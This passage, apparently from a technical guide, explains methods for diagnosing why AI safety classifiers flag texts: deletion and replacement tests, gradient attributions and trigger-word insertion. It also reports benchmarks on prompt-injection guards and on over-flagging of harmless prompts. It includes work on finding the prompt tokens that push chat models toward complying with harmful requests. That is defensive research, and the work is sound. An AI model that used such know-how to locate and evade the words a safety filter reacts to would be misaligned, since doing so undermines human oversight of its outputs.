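Here p is a class's share of the predictions on complete inputs, and q is its share on edited ones. If a guard flags 50% of a set of complete texts and 20% of the same texts with half their words missing, the bias is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) = 0.19. The bias is zero if the shares do not change.

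This measure assumes that random deletions should leave the shares unchanged, which is doubtful for a safety classifier. Many texts are unsafe because of a few words and may really be safe without them, so part of the 0.19 could be correct behaviour. Using only harmless texts avoids this problem, because a new flag on a harmless text with missing words is nearly always an error. But this approach can only reveal a bias towards "unsafe", unless one compares scores as well as flags.

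Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by rescaling and shifting the model's outputs, fitting the correction so that the prediction for an edited input matches the prediction for the complete one. Preferably, they fit a separate correction for each share of missing words. This reduced the bias in tests on images, tables and medical questions, the last with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But for a guard with a single log-odds score, the correction usually can't change the ranking of edits that remove the same amount of text. It is also fitted to restore the original prediction even where the deleted words were the evidence for it, so it could hide the effect an investigator is looking for.

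In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight newer large language models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they removed all the nouns, several models began giving the same answer to almost every item. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 87% of the items in one collection, up from 52% with complete sentences. For Muse Glimmer 30B, the share was between 96% and 99% on three collections.

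They separated this shift from the loss of information by recentring the scores. For each type of edit, they calculated the average score of each possible answer over all the items and subtracted it before choosing the answer with the highest score. They then calculated how much of its performance above chance each model had kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy on edited text − chance) / (accuracy on complete text − chance)

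DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its performance without recentring and 49% with it, so about a third of the apparent loss came from a general preference for one answer. For GPT-4o, recentring reduced the loss of accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points, about a quarter. These are general-purpose models, not safety classifiers, but guards that write a verdict are also language models choosing between a few answers, so the same test is worth running on them.

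An edit can also have less effect than it should. On one collection, the models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of their performance after all the nouns were removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute this mainly to shortcuts, such as negation words that hint at the right answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cautions that a language model may rely more on its prior knowledge than on the input. Masking a word might then leave the prediction unchanged even though the explanation was reasonable. The paper also warns that text written by a language model can contain patterns that another model recognises, and that a model may prefer its own writing. A smooth replacement from a language model might therefore lower a guard's score because of its style.

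### Score empty and neutral texts

None of the remedies above works on every guard, but an investigator can always compare the suspicious edit with other edits. The easiest comparison is to keep the guard's template and policy in place and score an empty text and a few bland messages of about the same length as the original. These scores show which verdict the guard tends toward when there is nothing to judge.

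Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, a method for testing explanations against random ones, use the score of an empty input to put the score of a fragment in proportion:

share retained = (score of the fragment − score of the empty text) / (score of the full text − score of the empty text)

A share of 1 means that the fragment scores as high as the full text, and a share of 0 means that it scores the same as an empty text. In the original invented classifier, the empty text has a z of −2 and the full question has a z of 2. "Ignores" alone has a z of −1, so its share is 0.25. "Kill" alone has a z of 3, so its share is 1.25. It scores higher than the full question because the full question includes "Python", which lowers the score.

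The share is unreliable when the empty text and the full text have similar scores, because the denominator is then close to zero. If a guard gives an empty text 0.60 and flags anything above 0.50, almost any fragment will seem sufficient. Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration, which uses a similar baseline (an input without content) to estimate a model's bias, made guards' confidence scores more accurate when they classified prompts.

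To measure how the guard reacts to broken sentences, which an empty text doesn't show, one can delete the same share of words from a few dozen harmless texts as the suspicious edit removed, and record the average change in log-odds. If the log-odds fall by 0.5 on these texts, which contained no evidence, a drop of 0.6 in the flagged text is only weak evidence that the deleted words triggered the guard. The correction is rough, because harmless texts usually score far below the threshold, and the same damage may have a different effect on a text close to it.

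### Run matched random deletions

For a closer comparison, the investigator deletes an equal amount of the flagged text at random places and checks whether deleting the suspected span lowers the score more. This check is necessary because random deletion can clear a flag by itself. In Subramanian and colleagues' tests, deleting 15% of the users' words at random cleared 17.7% of Llama Guard's flags.

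Suppose a safety classifier gives a gardener's 200-word post about wasps a score of 0.90, and a reviewer suspects that an eight-word phrase about destroying the nest is responsible. Deleting the phrase lowers the score by 0.40, to 0.50. The reviewer restores the text and deletes eight consecutive words at each of 20 random places outside the phrase, restoring the text each time. These deletions lower the score by 0.15 on average, and none lowers it by 0.40 or more. Deleting the suspected phrase therefore lowers the score by 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 more than the average random deletion.

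The reviewer can also calculate how surprising the result would be if the phrase were no different from the others. Basu and Chakraborty use the formula

p = (1 + number of random deletions that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random deletions)

The 1 in both the numerator and the denominator counts the suspected phrase itself. Here p = (1 + 0)/(1 + 20) = 1/21, or about 0.048. If the phrase were one more random choice, deleting it would produce the largest of the 21 drops about once in 21 times. A p-value of 1/21 is the lowest that 20 random deletions can give, so stronger evidence requires more runs. With 99 random deletions, the lowest possible value is 0.01.

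It is best to report both the excess and the p-value, because they measure different things. The p-value would also be 1/21 if deleting the phrase lowered the score by 0.40 and every random deletion lowered it by 0.39, but then the phrase itself would hardly matter. The excess may understate the effect of the evidence, because some of the random deletions may have removed evidence too. If one of them had lowered the score by 0.45, p would rise to 2/21, but the reviewer might have found a second trigger.

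The random deletions need to match the deletion of the suspected words in more than length. If the suspected words are scattered, the random ones should be too, because deleting 15 separate words damages a text more than deleting 15 consecutive words. In a conversation, the random words should come from the same speaker as the suspected ones. They can also come from the same message, which tests whether the exact words matter or only the message that contains them.

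The p-value is valid only if the reviewer suspected the phrase for a reason independent of these scores, such as their own reading of the text or the explanation in the guard's output. If the reviewer had tried every phrase and chosen the one with the largest drop in score, its drop would almost always exceed those from random deletions because of how it was chosen. One correction is to divide the p-value threshold by the number of phrases tried. With 60 phrases and a threshold of 0.05, the reviewer would need a p-value of at most 1/1,200, which requires at least 1,199 random deletions.

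Hase and colleagues show how much selection can achieve. They gave each method up to 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one gave better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons.

Comparison with random removals can overturn a result that looks convincing on its own. Basu and Chakraborty tested which steps mattered in the written reasoning of ten language models. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of questions, removing the supposedly important steps gave a comprehensiveness of 0.95, close to the maximum. But those steps scored higher than only 19% of the random sets, because removing almost any steps damaged the answer. In a separate test on seven smaller models, words chosen by attention or gradients did worse than random words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method.

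These controls can't help identify a trigger that another word duplicates, as "terminate" duplicates "kill" in the Python question. The suspected set has to include both words, so each random set should also contain two words.

### Repeat with a second operator

Deleting a random span leaves the same kind of gap as deleting the suspicious span, but one deletion may damage the text more than the other. For example, removing a verb usually disrupts a sentence more than removing an adjective. Replacing the suspicious span instead of deleting it gives a partly independent check, since a replacement can keep the grammar intact.

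Basu and Chakraborty compared deleting words with replacing them with words from other texts in the same collection, excluding replacements that could reveal the label. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, deleted or replaced the rest, and compared the resulting score with the scores of 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beat.

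| Model and task, words ranked by attention | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

The Llama explanation in the first row looks good when tested only with deletion, but worse than chance when tested only with replacement. The Qwen result hardly depends on the operator, so there is less reason to suspect that either edit produced it. For attention, changing the operator moved five of the 28 combinations of model and task across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

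Neither operator was consistently stricter. Deletion gave higher win rates in 67% of the cases with short texts, but replacement usually gave higher rates on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves little of it. These tests changed 80% of each text, so their results may differ less when an investigator removes one phrase.

The second operator has to suit the guard. When Basu and Chakraborty used an unknown-word token with GPT-2, the win rate for attention fell to 12.9%, compared with 59.8% with deletion. GPT-2 isn't trained to read that token, so the drop is weak evidence about the explanation.

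If replacing the phrase with neutral wording lowered the wasp post's score by only 0.05, the 0.40 drop from deleting the phrase would be weak evidence that its wording triggered the flag. Each type of edit also needs its own random comparisons, because replacing eight arbitrary words may lower the score by a different amount than deleting them.

### Prefer whole sentences

Removing a whole sentence usually leaves a text grammatical. Rychener and colleagues tested whether it also keeps embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent texts, closer to those of unedited texts than removing scattered words does. They removed either a random sentence or an equal number of scattered words from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They measured how far the collection of BERT embeddings moved using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points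 into another. The distance was 4.1 when they removed sentences and 8.6 when they removed scattered words.

In a second experiment, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the embeddings of original texts from those of edited ones. It was much better at detecting five missing words than one missing sentence, even though the average sentence in such passages has about 27 words. When a sentence was missing, its accuracy was close to guessing with BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, but with RoBERTa it could still often detect the edit. The pattern was similar for Wikipedia, newspaper articles, product reviews and Reddit posts.

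A smaller change in the embedding doesn't guarantee a smaller error in a safety score, and these encoders are older than current guards. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) offers newer evidence from language models that answer yes-or-no questions about passages. It measures how well the effects of the same deletions agree between pairs of models. The median agreement was 0.451 for whole sentences but only 0.168 for single words. Agreement was fairly good on how strongly a deletion changed the models' internal activations, but much lower on whether it pushed them towards "yes" or "no". Low agreement on single words would be expected if their effects depended largely on chance differences in training, but it could also arise because the effect of one word is often tiny and the models learned from different data.

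These results are another reason to test sentences before words, using other whole sentences of similar length as the random comparisons. A 200-word post may have only about a dozen sentences, so p can't fall below about 1/12 even if the suspected sentence has the largest effect. Once a sentence is found to matter, rewriting it without the suspected phrase is safer than leaving a gap. For example, "Wasps have built a nest under my roof and I want to destroy it" could become "Wasps have built a nest under my roof". Someone might write either sentence, so a large difference between their scores is less likely to come from broken grammar.

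## Comparison with gradients and other ways of highlighting text

Measuring a word's effect by deleting it requires only the classifier's score. An investigator with access to the classifier's weights can also estimate the effect without editing the text, by using the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when the word's embedding changes slightly. One calculation covers every word, so on a long text it takes far less computation than leave-one-out. The gradient method doesn't work on a hosted guard that returns only a score or a label.

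### Three kinds of gradient score

Inside the classifier, each token i is a vector xᵢ of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ has one entry for each of these numbers, which shows how fast the score f would rise if that number increased. The software runs the classifier forwards to get the score, then works backwards through the same calculations to get the gradients for all tokens at once. Three methods turn these gradients into one number per token:

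| Method | Importance of token i | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The length of ∂f/∂xᵢ, or the sum of its entries | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the points b + α(x − b), with α from 0 to 1) | Usually tens or hundreds of each |

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The baseline b is an input that stands for missing text, such as a vector of zeros at every token position. Integrated gradients moves all the tokens together from the baseline to their actual embeddings in small steps and averages the gradient over those steps. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the actual embeddings and the baseline.

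The length of a gradient has no sign, so it can't distinguish a word that raises the score from one that lowers it. Hase and colleagues instead add up the gradient's entries, which keeps a sign but makes the result depend on the model's arbitrary choice of embedding coordinates. Gradient times input is easier to interpret. It estimates how much the score would drop if the word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the score changed at a constant rate.

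For the invented classifier, k, t, g and p can stand in for the embeddings. The gradient of z with respect to k is 5(1 − t), which is 0 because "terminate" is present. "Terminate" gets 0 for the same reason, "ignores" gets 1 and "Python" gets −2. These values exactly match the leave-one-out results in log-odds because z changes at a constant rate with each variable when the others stay fixed, so the slope at one point gives the whole effect of removing the word.

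Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros gives different scores. When all four variables equal α, the gradient for k is 5(1 − α). Its average from α = 0 to α = 1 is 2.5, so "kill" and "terminate" get 2.5 each, while "ignores" still gets 1 and "Python" −2. These scores equal the Shapley values.

For z = −2 + 4ab, integrated gradients assigns each word a score of 2, while leave-one-out assigns each a score of 4. Comparing the two methods can therefore reveal duplicated and interdependent words, as the add-one-in test does.

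### Triggers too strong for a gradient to see

Real networks contain curves that flatten, and there a gradient and a deletion can give very different results. Suppose a classifier has a single trigger word and

z = −2 + 4 tanh(3k)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. With the word present, z is 1.98. The gradient at k = 1 is only 0.12, because the curve is almost flat there, but deleting the word lowers z by 3.98. Researchers call this saturation. The trigger is so strong that a slightly weaker version would have nearly the same effect, and gradient times input therefore makes it look unimportant. The opposite error occurs where a curve is steep. For z = −2 + 4k¹⁰, the gradient is 40, but deletion lowers z by only 4.

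*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes integrated gradients as a remedy for saturation. The method works because its path includes points where the curve is still rising. In the tanh example it gives 3.98, the same as deletion.

That figure assumes enough steps. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses five, while *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* tries 100 and 1,000. In the tanh example, five steps give 2.79 and 50 give 3.86, because the usual formula takes the gradient at the end of each step and most of the rise happens near the start. The scores of all tokens should add up to f(x) − f(b). If they don't, the calculation needs more steps.

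Probabilities make saturation worse. The gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.002 when p is 0.998. At a single point, the factor is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the ranking. It can change the ranking along a path, because it varies and gives more weight to the stretch where the score is near 0.5. Log-odds are therefore the better choice here too. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* treats the two scales as separate methods. With two numbers of steps and two baselines, it has eight versions of integrated gradients, so a result labeled only "integrated gradients" is incomplete.

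### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They wanted a baseline that conveys no signal, and found that zero vectors worked well for text, although no real input consists of them. Their explanation is that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the extreme case of an unimportant word.

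Other baselines use a mask token, a padding token or the average of all embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes all three for a RoBERTa classifier. It leaves the tokens that mark the start and end of the text unchanged in the baseline, so they get a score of exactly zero. The same approach suits the parts of a guard's prompt that should stay fixed.

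The paper also advises choosing a baseline with a score close to zero, so that the importance scores add up to the classifier's output. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019), which applied integrated gradients to toxic words and words for social groups, instead describes a baseline for which the classifier's output is as uncertain as possible. If the output is a probability, these recommendations conflict, because the most uncertain score is near 0.5. For diagnosing a flag, a baseline that the guard confidently scores as safe seems more useful, since the importance scores then account for the whole rise from safe to flagged.

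In the Python question, the baseline could be the same text with neutral words in place of "kill" and "terminate". Those words still get 2.5 each, but "ignores" and "Python" now get zero because they don't differ from the baseline. If the baseline replaces only "kill", that word gets zero too, since "terminate" is present along the whole path. Like deletion, integrated gradients compare the input with one particular alternative text.

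### Blended words are unfamiliar inputs too

The plain gradient and gradient times input avoid the distribution shift that deletions cause, because they use only the original text. Integrated gradients doesn't avoid it, because it also runs the model on points along a path from zero to the original embeddings. Halfway along the path, every token's embedding is halved, and half the embedding of "kill" usually doesn't correspond to any word. The path also changes every token at once, whereas deleting one word leaves the others intact.

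*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) measures this problem as the distance from each intermediate point to the nearest real word. It replaces the straight line with a path whose points lie close to real words. Another solution is to use a baseline that the model saw in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict masked tokens, so it learned to treat the mask token as "no information at this position". This makes the mask token a better baseline than a zero vector, and the same reasoning would apply to LLaDA-Guard. But such a model is presumably trained on tokens that are either masked or visible, so blends of the two may still be unlike its training data.

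*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients can work when the path stays close to normal inputs but performs poorly for large language models. With a zero baseline, the importance scores were highest on the earliest tokens and fell roughly exponentially through the text. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, where language models direct much of their attention to the first few tokens regardless of content. An investigator can check for this in a guard by moving the suspected sentence later in the text. If the high scores stay at the start instead of moving with the sentence, they reflect position more than content.

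### Gradients on guards that write a verdict

For a guard that writes its verdict, an investigator can take the gradient of the log-odds ℓ. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) does this on a related task. It asked two Phi-3 models whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from real use, and allowed only the answers "Evaluation" and "Deployment". It then applied integrated gradients with 50 steps to the difference between the two answers at the last position, and set the gradients for the surrounding instructions to zero so that only the prompt received scores.

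That last step hides the instructions' share of the total without removing it. If the instructions also change along the path, the remaining scores no longer add up to f(x) − f(b). Keeping the instructions unchanged in the baseline avoids this. For a reasoning guard, the gradient can't pass through sampled words. An investigator can hold one line of reasoning fixed and differentiate the verdict, but this has the same drawback as in the masking experiments on refusals.

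A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 50 steps take roughly as much as 150 ordinary runs. That is much less than leave-one-out needs for the 900-word conversation in the earlier example, but more than ten times what it needs for the twelve-word question. In Hase and colleagues' experiments on BERT, the plain gradient took about 0.3 seconds per text on the dataset with the longest texts. LIME took 18 seconds and integrated gradients took 79 seconds, although both were limited to about 1,000 passes.

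### Parallel Local Search and a test at equal cost

Hase and colleagues compared gradients with methods that edit the input, allowing up to 1,000 forward and backward passes for each explanation. They also introduced Parallel Local Search, which looks for the best set of words of a given size:

1. Draw ten random sets of that size and score each one by removing or keeping its words.
2. For each of the ten, swap one word in the set for one outside it. If any of the ten searches has already tried the result, continue swapping at random until a new set appears.
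3. Score the new set and move to it only if it is better than the current one.
4. Repeat until each search has used 100 runs, then take the best set found.

These are the average comprehensiveness scores, in percentage points, for ordinary BERT classifiers on 500 texts per dataset. Higher is better. The FEVER task is to check claims against documents, and the Evidence Inference task is to identify what a medical trial found.

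| Method | SNLI | BoolQ | Evidence Inference | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 7.08 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 1.52 | 3.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 34.01 | 16.80 | 26.51 | 17.81 | 15.53 |
| Anchors | 55.72 | 29.87 | 25.01 | 20.82 | 24.53 |
| LIME | 82.18 | 52.02 | 47.60 | 33.86 | 39.75 |
| Random search | 87.36 | 55.78 | 42.81 | 32.47 | 35.29 |
| Parallel Local Search | 87.95 | 72.78 | 56.31 | 37.72 | 39.95 |

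Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Integrated gradients did worse than random search on every dataset in the table, and the plain gradient did far worse than either.

The comparison favours the search methods in several ways. They choose sets of words with the same measure, and the same way of hiding words, that are later used to score those sets. Integrated gradients used a baseline of mask tokens and explained probabilities, which saturate. The numbers of runs were also less equal than they look, because the scores average over four set sizes and the search methods could use 1,000 runs for each size, while LIME used one ranking for all four.

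LIME may be a better choice than a search method when the text is long and the number of runs is limited. When Hase and colleagues limited the search methods to 250 runs per size, LIME had higher comprehensiveness than Parallel Local Search on the three datasets with the longest texts. The search methods still did better in 15 of the 24 comparisons overall, and LIME did better in eight.

Duplicated triggers can also stall a local search. In the Python question, adding "kill" to the words being deleted doesn't lower the score unless "terminate" is already among them, so the score doesn't reflect the progress. This is a minor problem with twelve words, which form only 66 pairs, but a bigger one with hundreds.

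De Cao and colleagues have a more basic objection to searching for small sets, which Hase and colleagues discuss. Suppose a model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient set can return a single 8, although the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault would then lie in the goal of the search, not in searching itself. Both points apply to explaining a flag. The single 8 correctly shows what would be enough for the same decision, but it is misleading about what the model used. Showing what the model used requires a method that gives every contributing word some credit, such as Shapley values or integrated gradients.

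### Newer comparisons

Evidence from current models is mixed and mostly concerns general language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied 60 cases in which a language model failed at a task. It compared the plain gradient with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through the network layer by layer. In tests that perturbed the input, the plain gradient led to a fix in 96.7% of cases and the other two methods in all of them. The paper concludes that gradients are less faithful, but the difference is only two cases. The gradient also spread its scores more thinly over the text, a clearer difference that makes a trigger harder to pick out.

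Subramanian and colleagues found that, on a subset of their conversations, MTAG-Probe ranked the responsible messages better (average precision 91.5) than gradient times input (83.1) or integrated gradients (76.0). Misogyny detection is closer to safety classification, and *PLEX* (2025) cites earlier work on it in which SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, gave more faithful explanations than gradient methods did.

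Such rankings depend on how the researchers replaced words when testing faithfulness. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* found that the order of the methods stayed consistent when language models wrote the edited texts, but differed significantly with other replacement methods. Deletion and marginalisation each scored best on its own metric because of the same kind of dependence. Choosing a method for a guard from any of these results would be unwise without trying it on that guard.

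### Gradients applied to prompts

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, used a plain gradient to find the parts of a prompt that push a chat model towards complying with a harmful request. They measured the model's willingness to help by the probability of a fixed reply, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The influence of each token is the length of the gradient of that reply's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding:

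influence = ‖∂ log P(reply | prompt)/∂xᵢ‖

This takes one forward and one backward pass. The method then selects the most influential quarter of the tokens and multiplies their embeddings by 0.3 for one model and 0.5 for the other, before the model writes its answer. Hu and colleagues call this soft removal. They chose it because earlier work had found that deleting such tokens makes answers to harmless questions noticeably worse.

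They suggest that the highlighted tokens can also explain a refusal, but the method has three weaknesses for this use. Its scores have no sign, so they don't show whether a token made refusal more or less likely. The method always selects a quarter of the tokens, so it would highlight about 50 words of the gardener's 200-word post even if one phrase were responsible. It also examines the chat model that would answer the prompt, which may respond to different words than the guard that flagged it.

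An investigator could adapt the method by replacing the fixed reply with the guard's "unsafe" verdict and using gradient times input to keep the sign. If they have access to the guard's embeddings, soft removal might also be a useful replacement operator. If the score falls steadily as a word's embedding shrinks, the result is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one edited input.

Dividing a word's score by its frequency in English is a riskier adjustment. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) used integrated gradients to find the words that make models refuse harmless requests, then made this adjustment to keep common words from outranking more informative ones. But if "kill" has a score of 2.5 and appears 100 times per million words, while a rare technical term has a score of 0.1 and appears once, the rare term's adjusted score is four times higher. The adjustment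 may be acceptable when collecting candidate words for further tests, but not when reporting what caused a flag, because a word's effect on the classifier doesn't depend on how common the word is.

### A guard trained to highlight words

A developer can train a guard to mark words as it gives its verdict, instead of calculating their importance afterwards. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a guard of this kind, in which two classifiers share a small DeBERTa encoder. One labels the prompt safe or unsafe, and the other labels each word. The three versions have between 22 million and 304 million parameters and take 8 to 15 milliseconds per prompt on an H100 graphics card, including the highlights. At that speed, running LIME with 1,500 edited copies, as in the paper's comparison, would take at least 12 seconds if the copies ran one after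 another.

The word labels for training came from GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked it twice about each prompt, once why the prompt was safe and once why it was unsafe. They used its answers only if it gave the correct verdict both times despite the leading questions. From those answers, they kept only the words that appeared in both. This labelled words in 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. On 150 prompts that a person also labelled, agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa between 0.44 and 0.55). Many of the disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as "kill" versus "kill someone".

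Training also penalizes the model more for mislabelling a word when the correct label is the one that word usually has. Islam and Surdeanu compare "How to kill someone?" with "How to kill a computer process?". If "kill" appears mostly in unsafe contexts, the model gets an extra penalty for mislabelling it in the first question but not in the second. This could make false alarms on harmless uses more likely, although Islam and Surdeanu report that the guard remained robust on harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary.

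To test whether the verdict depends on the highlighted words, they masked the one, two or three words that the guard most confidently labelled unsafe, then measured how well it still classified the prompts. These are the F1 scores for three versions, each tested on the same dataset it was trained on:

| Words masked | AEGIS 2.0, base model | WildGuardMix, large model | ToxicChat, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
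| None | 86.50 | 87.97 | 67.43 |
| 1 | 66.67 | 83.91 | 63.17 |
| 2 | 52.02 | 80.15 | 56.42 |
| 3 | 40.44 | 77.68 | 37.10 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the highlights are faithful. The steep fall on AEGIS 2.0 suggests that many verdicts there depend on the highlighted words. But the test has no random control, and masking any three words of a short prompt may remove much of its content. On WildGuardMix, most verdicts survived the masking, so the highlights explain less there. The design also doesn't force the two classifiers to agree, so the first can flag a prompt in which the second marks no words.

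The guard's highlights matched GPT-4o-mini's labels much better than those from LIME or SHAP did. On AEGIS 2.0, the large model's F1 score was 79.60, compared with 45.94 for SHAP and 31.74 for LIME. This test measured plausibility, and it favored the guard, which had learned from labels of the same kind. LIME and SHAP explained a different classifier and used those labels only to set a cut-off. If a classifier wrongly flags harmless questions because they contain "kill", a faithful explanation would highlight that word and score badly on this test, because GPT-4o-mini would not mark it as unsafe there.

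### Asking a guard for its evidence

Some guards explain their verdicts in writing and may quote the text they flag. *TRACE* tested how well these explanations point to the right passages. It has 5,000 examples, each with a prompt, a model's reasoning and its final response, in English or Chinese. Three large language models labelled every part and copied out the evidence. The benchmark kept evidence only if it appeared word for word in the source and came from a model that agreed with the majority verdict.

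Of the 18 guards in the benchmark, only four models from three families give explanations, so only these have evidence scores:

| Guard | Prompt | Reasoning | Final response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus, 14B | 9.53 | 14.56 | 13.25 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 10.74 | 12.58 | 9.92 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B | 10.53 | 13.08 | 12.03 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 11.68 | 14.88 | 13.71 |

The numbers are F1 scores for token overlap, out of 100. The larger YuFeng-XGuard scored between 84 and 88 for its verdicts on the same material, so a guard can classify a text correctly and still locate the evidence poorly.

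The overlap score penalizes short answers. If the annotated passage has 20 tokens and a guard cites only the one word that matters, the score is 2 × 1/(1 + 20), or 9.5 out of 100. An explanation that paraphrases the passage also shares few tokens with it. Low scores therefore don't prove that the guards identified the wrong text. But Subramanian and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about cited evidence, because models asked to pick out evidence nearly always cited some, even in conversations where none was annotated.

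Passages that a guard cites as evidence, or that a trained guard highlights, are still a good starting point for a deletion test with matched random deletions, because they are chosen before anyone measures the effect of deleting them. Gradient scores are also useful for making a shortlist when the text is long and the weights are available.

| Method | Needs | Cost for n units | What it can miss |
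|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Scores | n + 1 runs | Triggers that another word duplicates |
| Plain gradient or gradient times input | Weights | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Duplicated triggers, and strong triggers where the score has levelled off |
| Integrated gradients | Weights and a baseline | Often 50 or more forward and backward passes | Whether deleting one word would clear the flag |
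| LIME | Scores | Hundreds of runs or more | Combinations of words |
| Parallel Local Search | Scores and a set size | 250 to 1,000 runs per size | Other sets that work equally well |
| Token Highlighter | The chat model's weights | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Whether a word raises or lowers the score, and what the guard reacted to |
| Highlights from a trained guard | A guard built for it | No extra runs | Words the verdict used but the highlights left out, and the causes of another guard's flags |
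| Evidence cited by a guard | A guard that explains itself | A longer output | Words that affected the verdict but not the explanation |

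## Testing the suspected trigger on fresh text

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) shows that ProtectAIv2, an open classifier that looks for injected instructions, wrongly flags the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" Suppose a developer deletes "ignore", sees the flag clear, and gets the same result with a second replacement operator. This explains that one flag, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would also flag other harmless questions containing "ignore". The developer needs to know that before changing the classifier.

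### State the claim first

Testing a suspected trigger requires a prediction that could turn out wrong. "This classifier flags harmless questions about software more often when they contain *ignore* than when they contain *skip*" is testable because it specifies the word, the kind of text and the comparison. "The classifier overreacts to *ignore*" is too vague to test. The test needs new texts, since the text that suggested the word is certain to fit the prediction.

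A word can help trigger a flag in one text without triggering it in others. Suppose a classifier computes z = −2 + 4ab, where a and b are each 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it is not. Deleting a clears the flag, but inserting a into a fresh text without b leaves z at −2. The deletion result is still correct, but the trigger is a and b together. A word that fails the test alone is worth inserting again with some of its original neighbours, as in "ignore this warning".

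### Insert the word and a control word

The test has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred harmless texts of the kind the classifier normally receives.
2. Find a place in each text where the suspected word fits the grammar.
3. Make two copies of each text, one with the suspected word and one with a control word in the same place. The control should be the same part of speech and about as long and as common.
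4. Score the original and both copies with the deployed settings, and record the flags and the log-odds.

The control word is necessary because adding any word changes the text, just as deleting any word does in the comparison with matched random deletions. Both words go in the same place because position alone can affect the result. The developer can easily get natural sentences by collecting texts that already contain "skip" and changing it to "ignore". For half of the set, the developer can start from texts with "ignore" and change it to "skip", so that the edited version isn't always the one with the suspected word. The developer can also use several control words in case "skip" itself lowers the score.

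Suppose the classifier flags 46 of 200 texts with "ignore" and 8 with "skip", including 6 texts that it flags with either word. Let u be the number of texts flagged only with the suspected word, v the number flagged only with the control, and n the number of texts. Then

difference = (u − v)/n

standard error = √(u + v − (u − v)²/n)/n

Here u is 40 and v is 2, so the difference is 19 percentage points with a standard error of 2.9. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 to 25 points. Even a 13-point difference would be a serious problem for a service whose users often ask about software.

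A smaller effect, like that of "ignores" in the first invented classifier, may not show up in flag rates, so the average change in log-odds is worth reporting too.

### A test set of harmless texts with suspicious words

Li and Liu built NotInject to measure how often guards flag harmless text containing words that are common in prompt injection attacks. They ranked words by frequency in separate collections of attacks and ordinary requests, and looked for words that ranked much higher in the attacks. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove irrelevant candidates. Three people with security expertise then rated how often each remaining word appears in attacks, and Li and Liu kept the words that averaged above 3 out of 5.

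GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around the chosen words, and people checked them, so any flag on these texts is a false positive. The set has 339 texts: 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

Lek and colleagues ran eight guards on NotInject in 2026. These are the numbers of false positives out of 113:

| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
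| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 (0.88%) | 4 (3.54%) |
| WildGuard | 1 (0.88%) | 1 (0.88%) | 3 (2.65%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 (2.65%) |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 (1.77%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.88%) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |

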